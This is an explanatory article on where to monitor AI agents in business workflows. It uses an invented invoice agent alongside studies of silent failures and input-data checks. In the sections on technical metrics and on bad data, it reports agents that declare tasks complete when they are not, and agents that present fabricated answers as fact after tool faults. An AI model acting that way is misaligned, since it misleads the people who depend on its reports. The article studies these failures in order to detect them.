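# Where to place monitoring for AI agents in organisational workflows

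## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent inside a workflow?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment software. It relies on a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) to choose the steps. A workflow is the fixed sequence of steps an organisation follows to do a recurring piece of work, such as paying suppliers or compiling a weekly report. Organisations now put agents inside workflows, often without a person reviewing each case. To monitor such an agent, an organisation has to choose where in the workflow to take measurements, which is much of the difficulty. It then compares the measurements with what it expected and, if they differ, tells somebody who can act.

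### Agents, chatbots and ordinary automation

When a chatbot answers, a person decides what to do with the answer. That person acts as a monitor, even if nobody planned it, because a wrong answer has to get past them before it does harm. An agent acts directly, and the non-profit Partnership on AI argues in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that this changes the nature of the risk, since a failure can immediately lose money or break a process. An agent works in a loop: the model picks a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as what separates an agent from a single prompt or a fixed chain of model calls.

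Ordinary automation also acts, but it follows written rules. Offices commonly use robotic process automation (RPA), software that works through screens and copies fields according to a script. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), which compares RPA with agents in healthcare, cites earlier findings that people have to reconfigure the script when a page layout changes, while agents adapt better but may cost more to run. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) describes the shift to agents as one from deterministic rule execution to probabilistic reasoning.

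An agent's adaptability can make its errors harder to notice. A script that meets an unfamiliar form will often break, and somebody will notice. An agent is more likely to carry on and produce a result, which is the reason for using one, but the result is sometimes wrong.

### An invented agent that handles invoices

The example that follows is an invention and serves only as an illustration. A company receives 600 supplier invoices in a ten-hour working day, which makes 60 an hour, or one a minute. For each invoice, an agent does five things:

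1. It reads the invoice from a mailbox.
2. It extracts the data: supplier, amounts, bank details, order number.
3. It matches the data to a purchase order, the company's own record of what it ordered and at what price.
4. It queues the payment.
5. It posts the invoice to the ledger.

Doubtful cases go to a clerk. Payments leave the company once a day, in a batch.

Real products come fairly close to this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in the company's Business Central accounting software that watches a mailbox, extracts data from PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice. It asks a human supervisor for help when, for instance, it cannot identify the supplier with confidence. Its steps "aren't hardcoded". The agent moves through the software's pages much as a user would, and AI chooses each action based on the context. The product does less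 on its own than the agent in the illustration. It does not match purchase orders or detect anomalies, and according to Microsoft it posts no documents. The invented agent matches and posts invoices itself and also queues payments, with no human review of most invoices.

If each of the five steps were correct 99% of the time and errors were independent, about 95% of invoices would get through all five correctly, and around 29 of the day's 600 would not. An agent with a high success rate at each step can therefore still keep a clerk busy all day with corrections, if the clerk finds out about the errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues more generally that in many contexts, succeeding consistently across repeated trials matters more than being able to succeed at all.

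### Six places to measure

A monitoring point is a place in the workflow where the organisation measures something and compares it with what it expected. The invoice illustration has six, from the incoming data to the consequences for the company. The right-hand column lists some of the signals available at each point.

| Monitoring point | What is there in the illustration | A possible signal |
|---|---|---|
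| Inputs | Supplier emails arriving in the mailbox | Invoices received per hour |
| Model and software beneath the agent | The language model, its instructions, the text-recognition software, the link to the ledger | Score on a fixed set of invoices with known answers |
| Steps | The agent's searches, database queries and other tool calls for one invoice | Tool calls per invoice |
| Output | The extracted data, the match, the proposed payment | Share of sampled invoices in which a reviewer finds a mistake |
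| Effect in the system of record | Entries in the ledger, the database the company treats as authoritative | Invoices received minus invoices posted |
| Result for the business | Suppliers who have the right money on time | Supplier complaints per week |

A failure in invoice processing shows why the choice of place matters. Suppose a supplier redesigns its invoice and the agent starts to read the total before tax as the amount due. The purchase order also lists prices before tax, so the two amounts match. Invoices arrive at the usual rate, the model has not changed, the agent takes its usual steps, and every invoice has its ledger entry. Only somebody who compares the agent's output with the original invoice will see the mistake at once. Otherwise, it will come to light when the supplier complains a few weeks later.

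Suppose instead that a new mail rule diverts one supplier's messages to another folder. The agent handles everything it receives correctly, so a reviewer would find no fault in its output. Counting that supplier's incoming invoices would quickly expose the problem.

Measurements near the start of the workflow are generally available earlier than those near the end, but they are less direct evidence of the outcomes the company cares about. For example, a drop in incoming invoices could be due to a broken mailbox or a public holiday.

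### Signals, baselines and alarms

A signal is the quantity measured at a monitoring point, such as the number of invoices received in an hour. Its baseline is its normal range, which is needed to judge whether a measurement is unusual. If nearly every working hour in the illustration brings between 45 and 75 invoices, then twelve invoices between ten and eleven o'clock falls outside the baseline, and someone should look into it.

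Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the moment someone able to act learns of it. If the invented agent starts misreading invoices at nine in the morning and the clerk finds out at two, the delay is five hours, and about 300 invoices have gone through. The consequences get much worse once the daily batch leaves, because the clerk then has to ask suppliers for money back instead of correcting a queue. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions among the irreversible actions of agents.

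Recall and precision describe how good a monitor is. Recall is the share of real failures it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real failures. Suppose the agent mishandles 20 of the day's 600 invoices. A monitor raises 25 alarms, each about a different invoice, and 15 of those invoices were mishandled. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%.

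Recall and precision are each easy to inflate alone. A monitor that flags all 600 invoices has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 3%. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a useless monitor that never flags anything still classifies 580 of the 600 invoices correctly, or 97%. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can build agents, includes a task in which the agent must pick out supplier invoices that a person should stop and review. It scores recall separately from accuracy and calls missed cases the costly error for this kind of work.

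An alarm that reacts faster to serious failures also tends to fire more often for minor ones. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the example of a web service whose target, or service level objective (SLO), is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. An alarm that fires whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but it can also fire up to 144 times a day while the service still meets its target. If the error rate must stay that high for an hour before the alarm fires, there are fewer unnecessary alarms, but a total outage uses up 140% of the month's permitted errors before anyone is alerted.

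Those rules suit services with heavy traffic, but an invoice agent handles relatively few requests. At 60 invoices an hour, one bad invoice puts that hour's error rate at 1.7%, roughly seventeen times the threshold in Google's example. Google's suggestions for services with few requests include sending artificial requests through the system and pooling several small services. Google also says that investigating every failure may make business sense when each request is valuable and nobody retries it, which is probably the case for supplier invoices.

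### What NIST counts as monitoring

The closest thing to an official overview of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It defines post-deployment monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, from the time the system enters at least partial working operation. Under this definition, a monthly sample of invoices and an alarm that runs every minute both count as monitoring.

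The team began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, held three workshops in April and May 2025, and extended its reading to 87 papers with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it can't establish which monitors work because the team did not test any.

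Rao and colleagues arrive at six categories, which sort monitoring by its purpose:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does the infrastructure deliver a consistent service?
- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to the people who deal with it, and are its outputs of high quality?
- **Security:** where is the system open to attack and misuse?
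- **Compliance:** does the system adhere to the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- **Large-scale impacts:** do the system's wide downstream effects promote human flourishing?

For an agent in a routine workflow, functionality matters most. Operational monitoring supports it, because an agent that cannot reach its mailbox cannot process invoices. Human factors also matter, because the clerk has to understand why the agent sent them an invoice and can only handle so many. Security and compliance are real concerns for any system that makes payments based on an email, but they need their own specialists and methods. A single company cannot see large-scale impacts in its own ledger.

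Practitioners also reported some very basic gaps in functionality monitoring. One workshop participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to measure against. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed also describes such answers as often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. In the invoice illustration, the company can count its incoming invoices from the first day, but somebody has to read them again to find out how many the agent read correctly. Who should do the monitoring was also an open question.

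### Why testing before release is not enough

An organisation still needs to monitor an agent that it has tested thoroughly before switching it on. Rao and colleagues call such tests valuable, but most take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use. An agent can also give different results when it does the same task twice, so one correct run is weaker evidence that it works reliably than it would be for a conventional program.

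The size of the tests matters too. Microsoft reports that it checked the accuracy of its Payables Agent on 150 different PDF invoices of varying completeness and complexity, but it doesn't give the score. In the illustration, 150 invoices is a quarter of one day's work. Even if the agent processed all 150 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 12 bad invoices every day. The rate could be higher still if the test invoices don't resemble the ones the company receives.

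A bigger test would narrow the range, but the result would still describe only the agent, the suppliers and the accounting software as they were on the day of the test. Suppliers redesign their invoices, staff alter the purchase-order system, and the provider may replace the language model with a new version.

### Why uptime, latency and error rates miss wrong work

Software teams developed good habits for monitoring running systems long before language models. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four "golden signals" for a user-facing service: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (the rate of requests that fail) and saturation (how full the system is). Many teams also track uptime, the share of time the system is available.

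These measures mostly show whether the system is running. When the hypothetical agent starts reading totals before tax, the mailbox is still reachable, the model answers at its normal speed and the ledger accepts every entry. Uptime is 100% and the software reports no errors, but the company underpays one supplier on every invoice. Google recognises this gap even for ordinary websites, where a server can return a success code with the wrong content and only an end-to-end test detects it. Google's scheme counts wrong content as an error, but the usual error counter misses it.

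The gap is wider with agents because they produce fluent text about their own work. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) points out that an agent can stop before the task is finished, raise no error and still answer fluently. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) documents agents that report a task as complete when the state of the system shows otherwise. Either problem can become a silent failure, where nobody who could act on it is told because the system appears to be working.

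Ordinary technical monitoring still catches many faults. If Microsoft's agent loses access to its mailbox, or its calls to the language model fail, it stops and notifies its users. But the same product has limits that technical indicators may miss. It skips any email with more than ten attachments and processes no more than 500 invoices a day. The company in the illustration, which receives 600 invoices a day, would reach that limit every working day, possibly with normal latency and an error rate of zero. Comparing the number of invoices received with the number processed would reveal the missing 100.

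## Why do failures stay hidden, and who finally notices them?

Engineers who run large computer systems knew about silent failures well before anyone put language models into workflows. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. A machine that crashes is fairly easy to deal with, because other software detects the crash and moves the work elsewhere. Components that kept running but ran badly, such as a network switch that randomly dropped some data, were harder to deal with. The team judged from first-hand experience that these "gray failures" caused most cloud incidents.

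Huang and colleagues define a gray failure as one in which at least one of a system's users, whether a person or another program, observes that the system is unhealthy while its own failure detector indicates that it is healthy. They call this gap "differential observability". Repairs depend on the detector, so they begin when it detects a problem, possibly before any user is affected, but nothing happens when only a user notices the problem.

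In one kind of incident at Azure, some virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems, for instance because of a faulty driver. The software that managed them relied on heartbeats, regular messages showing that a component is still running. The heartbeats travelled through the host computer by a local route that still worked, so the machines looked healthy, and no recovery began until a customer reported the problem. More frequent heartbeats wouldn't have helped. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of a system's health and imitating what users do, for example by sending test messages between servers. The problem has not gone away. Li and Huang presented several case studies from Azure in a 2024 conference talk, *Gray Failure*.

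In the invoice illustration, the agent misreads the total before tax as the amount due. The underpaid supplier is the user, and the company's technical dashboard, which stays green, is the failure detector. Gray failures in the cloud often grow until the system breaks down and the detector registers them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that slowly uses up a computer's memory. An agent that reads the wrong total may never get worse, so the company can't count on a breakdown to expose the error.

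### What language models add

A language model can also turn an internal error into false output that is coherent and fits the context. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls this a "fail-plausible" failure. Unlike a gray failure, where the detector lacks information, a fail-plausible failure gives a person false information that looks like normal work, and so a reason not to investigate.

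Wei Wu, an independent researcher, observed this in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and operates. It has run continuously on a single Mac since early March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, write summaries and send them to Wu through messaging apps, using models from eight providers. Wu protects the system with 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 checks that the system still follows its own written rules.

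The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. To qualify, an incident had to reach the running system, continue for a time while every automatic indicator stayed green, and end with a full postmortem, a written reconstruction of what went wrong. Each postmortem had to trace the chain of causes from the first event to what the user saw, and explain why the failure happened then and not earlier. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism recurred in unrelated jobs.

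| Mechanism | Incidents | Typical silence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented limit of about 4,000 characters |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | Days | The model left out a line of its answer, and every later field moved up by one |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | Hours to days | A used-up free quota reached Wu only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
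| Polluted input turned into false content | 4 | Hours to days | Error messages became a report of a "platform crisis" |
| Skipped operational step or misleading diagnosis | 8 | Up to 60 days | The operating system blocked a backup, and also the tools that Wu used to investigate it |

The "502" example shows that a failure can stay silent even when an alert arrives. An evening summary failed two days in a row because daytime jobs had used up a provider's free quota. The provider's response gave that reason, but three pieces of software each dropped part of the explanation, and the message that reached Wu contained nothing to act on. Wu counts a failure as silent unless a person receives the error in a form they can use.

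Most of the mechanisms are not specific to language models. Skipped steps and lost error messages, which cause trouble in any software, account for 13 of the 22 incidents. Even in the class about false content, one incident involved no invention by a model. A weekly review failed to get an answer from its model, so a fallback script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had written it. That leaves three incidents in which a model produced a falsehood from bad input. In one, a technical alert had entered the chat history, and when Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change a security setting on the Mac. In another, a summary announced the public release of a software version that existed only in Wu's internal notes.

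### How an error message became a "platform crisis"

The remaining incident began with a nightly job that looks for themes across about 290 notes. A model first extracts findings from the notes, and a second step combines them into an analysis. The failure developed as follows:

1. Some text that the system had collected from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted the program that was writing a request to the model, so the request went out incomplete.
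3. The software that forwards requests to models rejected it with a "400" error, the standard web code for a bad request.
4. A logging function wrote the error message into the program's normal output. The next program stored that output as findings from the notes.
5. The model in the combining step received error messages where it should have received findings, along with an instruction to look for themes. It wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
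6. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

Wu divides the causes of such incidents into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger was the malformed character. The amplifier was the shared channel for log messages and data, which carried a small technical fault into the material for the analysis. The concealer, meaning the missing element that hides a failure until a person notices, was probably the lack of any check that the stored material consisted of findings. The polished analysis made the gap harder to see because it had the same form as on any other day.

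The distinction matters for repairs because every recurrence in the study followed a repair that had dealt only with the trigger. Removing the malformed character would not have been enough, since others will always come from the web. Wu made changes at several points and considers the decisive one a single instruction that sends log messages to a separate channel.

Something similar could happen in the invoice example. Suppose the purchase-order database is overloaded and returns an error message instead of the order. The agent normally receives an order at this step, so it writes "amount agrees with purchase order" in its notes and queues the payment. The overload is the trigger, and the amplifier is a design that passes error messages to the model as though they were orders. The agent's note is the concealer, because it looks exactly like the notes on invoices it matched correctly.

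### How long the failures lasted

Wu reports silent periods of between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved notes under a file name that the surrounding software treated specially. The file's contents switched the assistant into a mode in which it answered every message with a short acknowledgement, and another component removed that acknowledgement before delivery. Wu therefore received no replies, even though each component worked as designed.

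The 60-day case involved a backup to an external disk. Wu rejected six explanations before finding that the Mac's security system was denying access. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal.

These durations are less precise than they look. Wu elsewhere calls the backup case a 60-day investigation, and testing six explanations took several weeks, so some of the 60 days must have passed after Wu knew that something was wrong. The paper also describes a nine-hour outage, shorter than the supposed minimum, during which three alarms failed. The leftover headings in the weekly review went unnoticed for weeks, although Wu's summary gives "hours to days" for that class of failure. It is safer to conclude that failures often went unnoticed for several days than to rely on either end of the range.

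Even so, the delays are long enough to matter in a payment workflow. Wu estimates that detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. If the hypothetical invoice agent failed for three working days before anyone noticed, it would have handled 1,800 invoices and the company would have sent out three batches of payments.

According to Wu, how long a fault stays hidden depends on how far it is from anything that observes it, rather than on how complicated the code is. A mistake inside one program usually comes to light at the next test or run. The faults that stayed hidden longest arose between components that each worked correctly, such as a program and the operating system beneath it. In the invoice workflow, a test of the agent alone does not cover the agent's connections to the mailbox, the purchase-order database or the ledger.

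### Who noticed

People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at what the system delivered, as any user would, while unit tests found almost none. They noticed that a summary looked shallow, or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to check the output this way, with no programming allowed, and continued to find more failures than the automatic checks did.

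The last result follows largely from the design of the study. A fault that a test catches before release never becomes a silent incident, so it can't appear among the 22. The study therefore shows what got past the tests, but not how much they prevented. The same caution applies to Wu's review of the first 15 incidents, which found that the rule checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. More usefully, the review found that in 12 of the 15, the reason was that the checks did not cover that kind of problem at all. After Wu added new checks, they blocked at least half of the relevant recurrences in 13 of the 15 cases. Tests and checks are good at stopping known failures from returning, but somebody has to discover each failure first.

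The 70% figure is also closer to an informed impression than a count, since Wu labels the shares "qualitative" and gives other channels only as "high" or "rising". Wu and Claude, an AI model from Anthropic that helped to build the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators. Claude also helped to write the postmortems and the paper. Wu acknowledges that the share may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

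The study also omits failures that nobody had found by the time it ended, so the true delays could be longer. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, identifies the same bias in postmortems and lists of reported bugs. Engineers fix the failures that monitoring catches, and the others persist because nothing flags them.

A follow-up study shows that "reading the output" has to include noticing what is missing. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, which describes an attempt to automate the reader's job, Wu (2026) labelled 24 incidents from the same system, including the original 22. Sixteen left no faulty text for a user to read. If people found 70% of the incidents, roughly half of their discoveries must have started from something else, such as a message that never came. This study also had no independent annotators.

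This is a serious limit for organisations. Wu knew which reports to expect each day and read them personally. The hypothetical invoice agent writes to a ledger, and no one except perhaps the supplier is waiting for a particular invoice to be entered.

### What evidence from organisations adds

Many organisations do have people working closely with their agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems in pilot or production use, and fewer than 86 people answered each question. Of 67 respondents, 92.5% had agents that mainly served people rather than other software. Of 60 respondents, 68% said a person intervened after at most ten steps. Of 31 respondents, 74% said their evaluations included checks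 of the outputs by experts, operators or users.

These results show where teams look for errors, but the survey didn't record who discovered actual failures or how long that took. The researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks, so the sample may over-represent careful teams. The data are also about a year old, and organisations may now let their agents do more between checks.

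One team in the interviews had built agents to help clinicians obtain approval from insurers, but had no quick way to check the agents' work. Its feedback came only from delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. The invoice example is much closer to this case than to Wu's daily summaries, because a payment can look correct until the supplier compares it with its own records.

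*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best comparison of people with automatic monitors, based on Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative-AI services, compared with 3.8% in the others.

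Wu's study has no such comparison group. Chen and colleagues also include failures that monitors caught, which probably explains much of the difference between their 38.3% and Wu's 70%. Their result does not prove that language models cause the gap between generative-AI services and other services, because nearly half of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The records cover the provider's cloud services, not agents in a customer's workflow, and end in early 2024.

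The types of incident do suggest that the technology plays some part. In 14.5% of the serious incidents, a model ran without a technical error but returned an invalid result. In some cases, faulty processors produced gibberish. Users often reported these incidents, as one would expect if the monitors check whether a response arrives but not whether it makes sense.

Relying on people to detect failures also slows the response. Engineers passed 14.3% of the human-reported generative-AI incidents to another team, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors. An automatic report usually identifies the failing service, while a customer may know only that the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar problem at Azure, where teams blamed each other because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

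Research on public incidents supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is much weaker. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent and put the median time to detection for all 36 at 72 hours. Bajaj defines a silent incident as one that came to light only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint, so people found all the silent incidents by definition. Many of the cases do not involve agents, and one concerns the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. Incidents that reach courts and regulators are also unusually severe. Bajaj's reference list gives Wu's first paper a different title and different authors, which is another reason not to rely on the numbers.

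*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides better evidence that tests can pass while the work is deficient. It examined 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which passing unit tests concealed a missed security requirement. The blind spot Wu describes is therefore not confined to one person's assistant. Because these were runs on research datasets, they do not show how long a company would take to notice such failures.

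### An agent that went stale for months

Staff who review an agent's output at first may later stop, as happened at SaaStr, a media and events business for software companies that runs almost 30 AI agents. When staff set up one of the agents, they read every conversation and email it produced. It worked well, so they stopped checking it and turned to new ones.

About four months before anyone noticed a problem, a bug in the vendor's platform began to block some new data from reaching the agent. Roughly two months later, the amount getting through fell further, to a fraction of what it had been. The agent still answered, and enough new data arrived to make the answers seem current. No alert went off at SaaStr or at the vendor, and the vendor did not know that its bug was affecting this customer.

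Staff found the failure when they logged into the system after months away and investigated results that felt "slightly off". The agent seemed to lack information about the company's recent content and conference sessions. Staff traced the problem and reported it, and the vendor fixed it the same day. The failure took four months to detect and one day to repair, which is consistent with Wu's estimate that detection takes far longer than repair.

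SaaStr says the delay occurred because its staff made daily checks on the agents that bring in revenue, and this one was useful but had no direct link to sales. This is one company's account of its own mistake, which has not been independently confirmed and doesn't quantify the harm. But it is a clear example of a failure that neither the developer nor the deployer was set up to see. The vendor could observe its platform but didn't know what this agent ought to know, and SaaStr's staff, who did know, had stopped checking it.

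SaaStr's staff could at least recognise a stale answer once they looked. In the invoice illustration, the people who can recognise a failure are spread across several organisations, and some of them have little reason to report it. An underpaid supplier will eventually complain, but one that receives the same payment twice may not notice or may keep quiet. The clerk is the one employee whose job is to catch misread invoices, but sees only those the agent marks as doubtful and so never sees the ones it confidently misreads.

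## What happens when a routine input changes, arrives late or stops?

The agent in the invoice illustration depends on more than the invoices themselves. A mail rule has to put suppliers' messages in the right folder. A price list has to arrive every morning so that the purchase orders show current prices. The tables of exchange rates, tax codes and suppliers' bank details have to be up to date, and each supplier has to keep using an invoice layout the agent can read.

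Several departments and a few hundred outsiders look after these inputs, and most of them don't know that an agent depends on them. Somebody who tidies up old mail rules, for example, has no reason to warn the finance department. This mattered less when a clerk did the work, because a clerk who normally gets an invoice a minute will ask why none have come for half an hour. An agent doesn't check for such changes unless somebody builds the check in.

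### Five ways an input can fail

**Missing data.** A script that tries to open a missing file usually stops with an error, but an agent that requests a purchase order and gets none still receives some text, which it has to interpret. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes add-on components for agents, gives the example of a service that returns a success code with the words "Service under maintenance" or "No results found". Agents often take such a reply as the correct final answer. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents against faults, counts an agent as correct if it treats an empty result as missing data rather than a negative answer. In the invoice example, an agent that failed to do this would read "the database returned no order" as "we never ordered this". If the invoices themselves stop arriving, the agent sits idle and shows no sign of a fault.

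**Late data.** When new data is late, the old data is usually still there, and an agent may use it, as many scripts would. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a case where a change succeeds but a program that checks shortly afterwards still reads the old state. If an invoice arrives before its order has reached the database, a script that needs an exact order number will reject the invoice, but an agent may match it to a similar order from last month.

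**Changed format.** An agent copes better than a script when the fields on a form have moved, but it is less safe when it has to write a request in the format another service expects. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent variations of one query to a commercial API (an interface through which programs request data). With the company size written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 records. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter, so it had evidently ignored the filter. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned none. Every response carried a success code. Ye and Dang, who work for a company called Monid, show that such services exist but not how common they are. A conventional program would get the same wrong answers from the same requests, but it sends a request that a programmer has tested, whereas an agent may write a new one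 each time.

The values in a routine input can change meaning while the format stays the same, for example when a supplier starts quoting prices per box instead of per piece. A script that allows prices to differ by at most 5% would stop, but an agent with more discretion might conclude that the supplier has raised its prices.

**Out-of-date reference data.** A stored tax rate or list of product codes may stay the same after the real one has changed. Ordinary software would also go on using the old table, so it has no advantage over an agent here. But an analyst who writes a database query by hand has to choose the codes and may notice that one is missing, while someone who asks an agent sees only the answer.

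### The surplus cans

A drinks manufacturer reportedly produced several hundred thousand surplus cans because its AI system did not recognise new holiday labels. The system treated the labels as a sign of an error and kept triggering more production. CNBC reported the case in March 2026, and the Romanian news outlet Știrile ProTV summarised the report.

The evidence is thin. The story comes from one person, John Bruggeman, the chief information security officer of the technology company CBTS, and the manufacturer is not named. The summary by Știrile ProTV doesn't give the date, the cost or who noticed the problem. It also doesn't establish that the system used a language model, so this may have been a failure of image recognition rather than of an agent in the sense used here. It is unclear why an apparent error would lead to more production. Perhaps the system counted only the cans it recognised,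 so stock seemed to be running out, but that is a guess.

If the story is accurate, the labels were as the company intended, and the fault was that nobody had prepared the system for them. The share of unrecognised labels is simple to measure, and it would presumably have jumped as soon as the new cans reached the line.

Starbucks confirmed that it had dropped an AI app that counted milk, syrups and other supplies. It did so nine months after deploying the app, following reports of inaccuracies (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has shown that changed packaging caused the inaccuracies, so the case does not corroborate the story about the cans.

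### A health-insurance query with three mistakes

The consultancy Thoughtworks gives more detail about a failure at a healthcare analytics platform, which it also does not name. The platform let insurance analysts ask questions in ordinary language. A clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure who were covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the standard US public insurance for older people. The agent returned a number that looked reasonable.

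The reviewer found that the agent had included people with standard Medicare, started the period a year too early, and used an outdated grouping of diagnosis codes that left out newly added codes for heart failure. The platform's end-to-end evaluation had missed all three mistakes because the query ran and the answer was plausible.

Outdated definitions explain only one of the mistakes. Thoughtworks traced the mix-up of insurance plans to missing descriptions in the data, which a different team looked after. The wrong start date appears to have come from misreading the question. Checking how old the definitions were would have removed one mistake, but the number would still have been wrong.

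This is Thoughtworks' own account, and the consultancy uses it to introduce a method it recommends. The account omits how far off the number was and whether anyone had acted on earlier answers. Still, the mechanism is common, and someone who knew the subject found the problem, as in most of Wu's incidents.

### How often agents notice bad data

Controlled experiments give better evidence than these cases. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server. Each run had one of nine planned faults, such as a locked database or a result with missing rows. Across 2,100 such runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, reported a failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.

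The kind of fault made a large difference to how often agents gave false answers. When a tool refused access, agents mostly admitted that they could not do the task, but made up an answer in 15.3% of runs. When a tool returned incomplete data, they gave a false answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent received only half the rows, so it reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

In a second experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty tool the same but varied what the tool returned. Incomplete data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8%, and an explicit message that the data was unavailable in 16.0%. This suggests that an incomplete price list is a greater risk to the company in the illustration than a missing one.

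The 38.3% is probably too low for data that really was incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row to begin with. However, none of the four agents used one of the strongest models of late 2026. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4, gave false answers in 5.5% of all runs, but in 27.2% of those with the incomplete-data fault.

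*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a tool call goes wrong. Six models worked through 24 tasks, with a fault injected into one tool call in most trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60%. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, although some of those involved genuine errors in the test environment.

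More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when they removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning. But Kraishan found that models built to reason at length before acting detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their sibling models. Kraishan compared separate models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked. Neither result gives a company much reason to buy a reasoning model instead of checking the agent's inputs.

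### Checking a file before the agent uses it

Most checks on incoming data are ordinary code and need no language model. Suppose the price list in the illustration normally arrives at six in the morning with about 8,000 rows. The company could run these checks before releasing the file to the agent:

1. **Arrival:** is the file there by 6:15?
2. **Count:** does it have roughly as many rows as yesterday's, say within 2%?
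3. **Format:** does every row contain an item number, a price above zero and a currency that the company uses?
4. **Mix of values:** have far more prices changed than usual? If 1% change on a normal day and 60% have changed today, somebody may have switched the currency or the unit.
5. **Age:** does the date inside the file match today's date?

Each check catches a fault that the others miss. A price list with half its rows missing can arrive on time, but it fails the row count. A list in the wrong unit has the right number of rows and the right format, but its prices have changed too much. If a faulty job resends yesterday's file, only the date check catches it.

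The arrival check is a heartbeat check, an alarm that goes off when an expected event doesn't happen by its deadline. It has to run on a clock outside the agent, because an agent that starts work when a file arrives won't start, or report a problem, if the file never comes. The company uses it to check that the work has arrived, unlike the heartbeats at Azure, which showed that a machine was running.

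### How long a silence is suspicious?

Unlike a price list, supplier invoices have no deadline, so the company has to decide how long the mailbox may stay empty before somebody investigates. If invoices arrive independently of each other and at a steady average rate, the company can use the Poisson distribution to decide. The probability that none arrives in a given period is e^−m, where m is the number expected in that period and e is about 2.718.

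At 60 invoices an hour, the company expects ten in ten minutes, so the probability of receiving none in that time is e^−10, or about 0.005%. For a supplier that sends two an hour, the probability of receiving none in two hours is e^−4, or about 1.8%.

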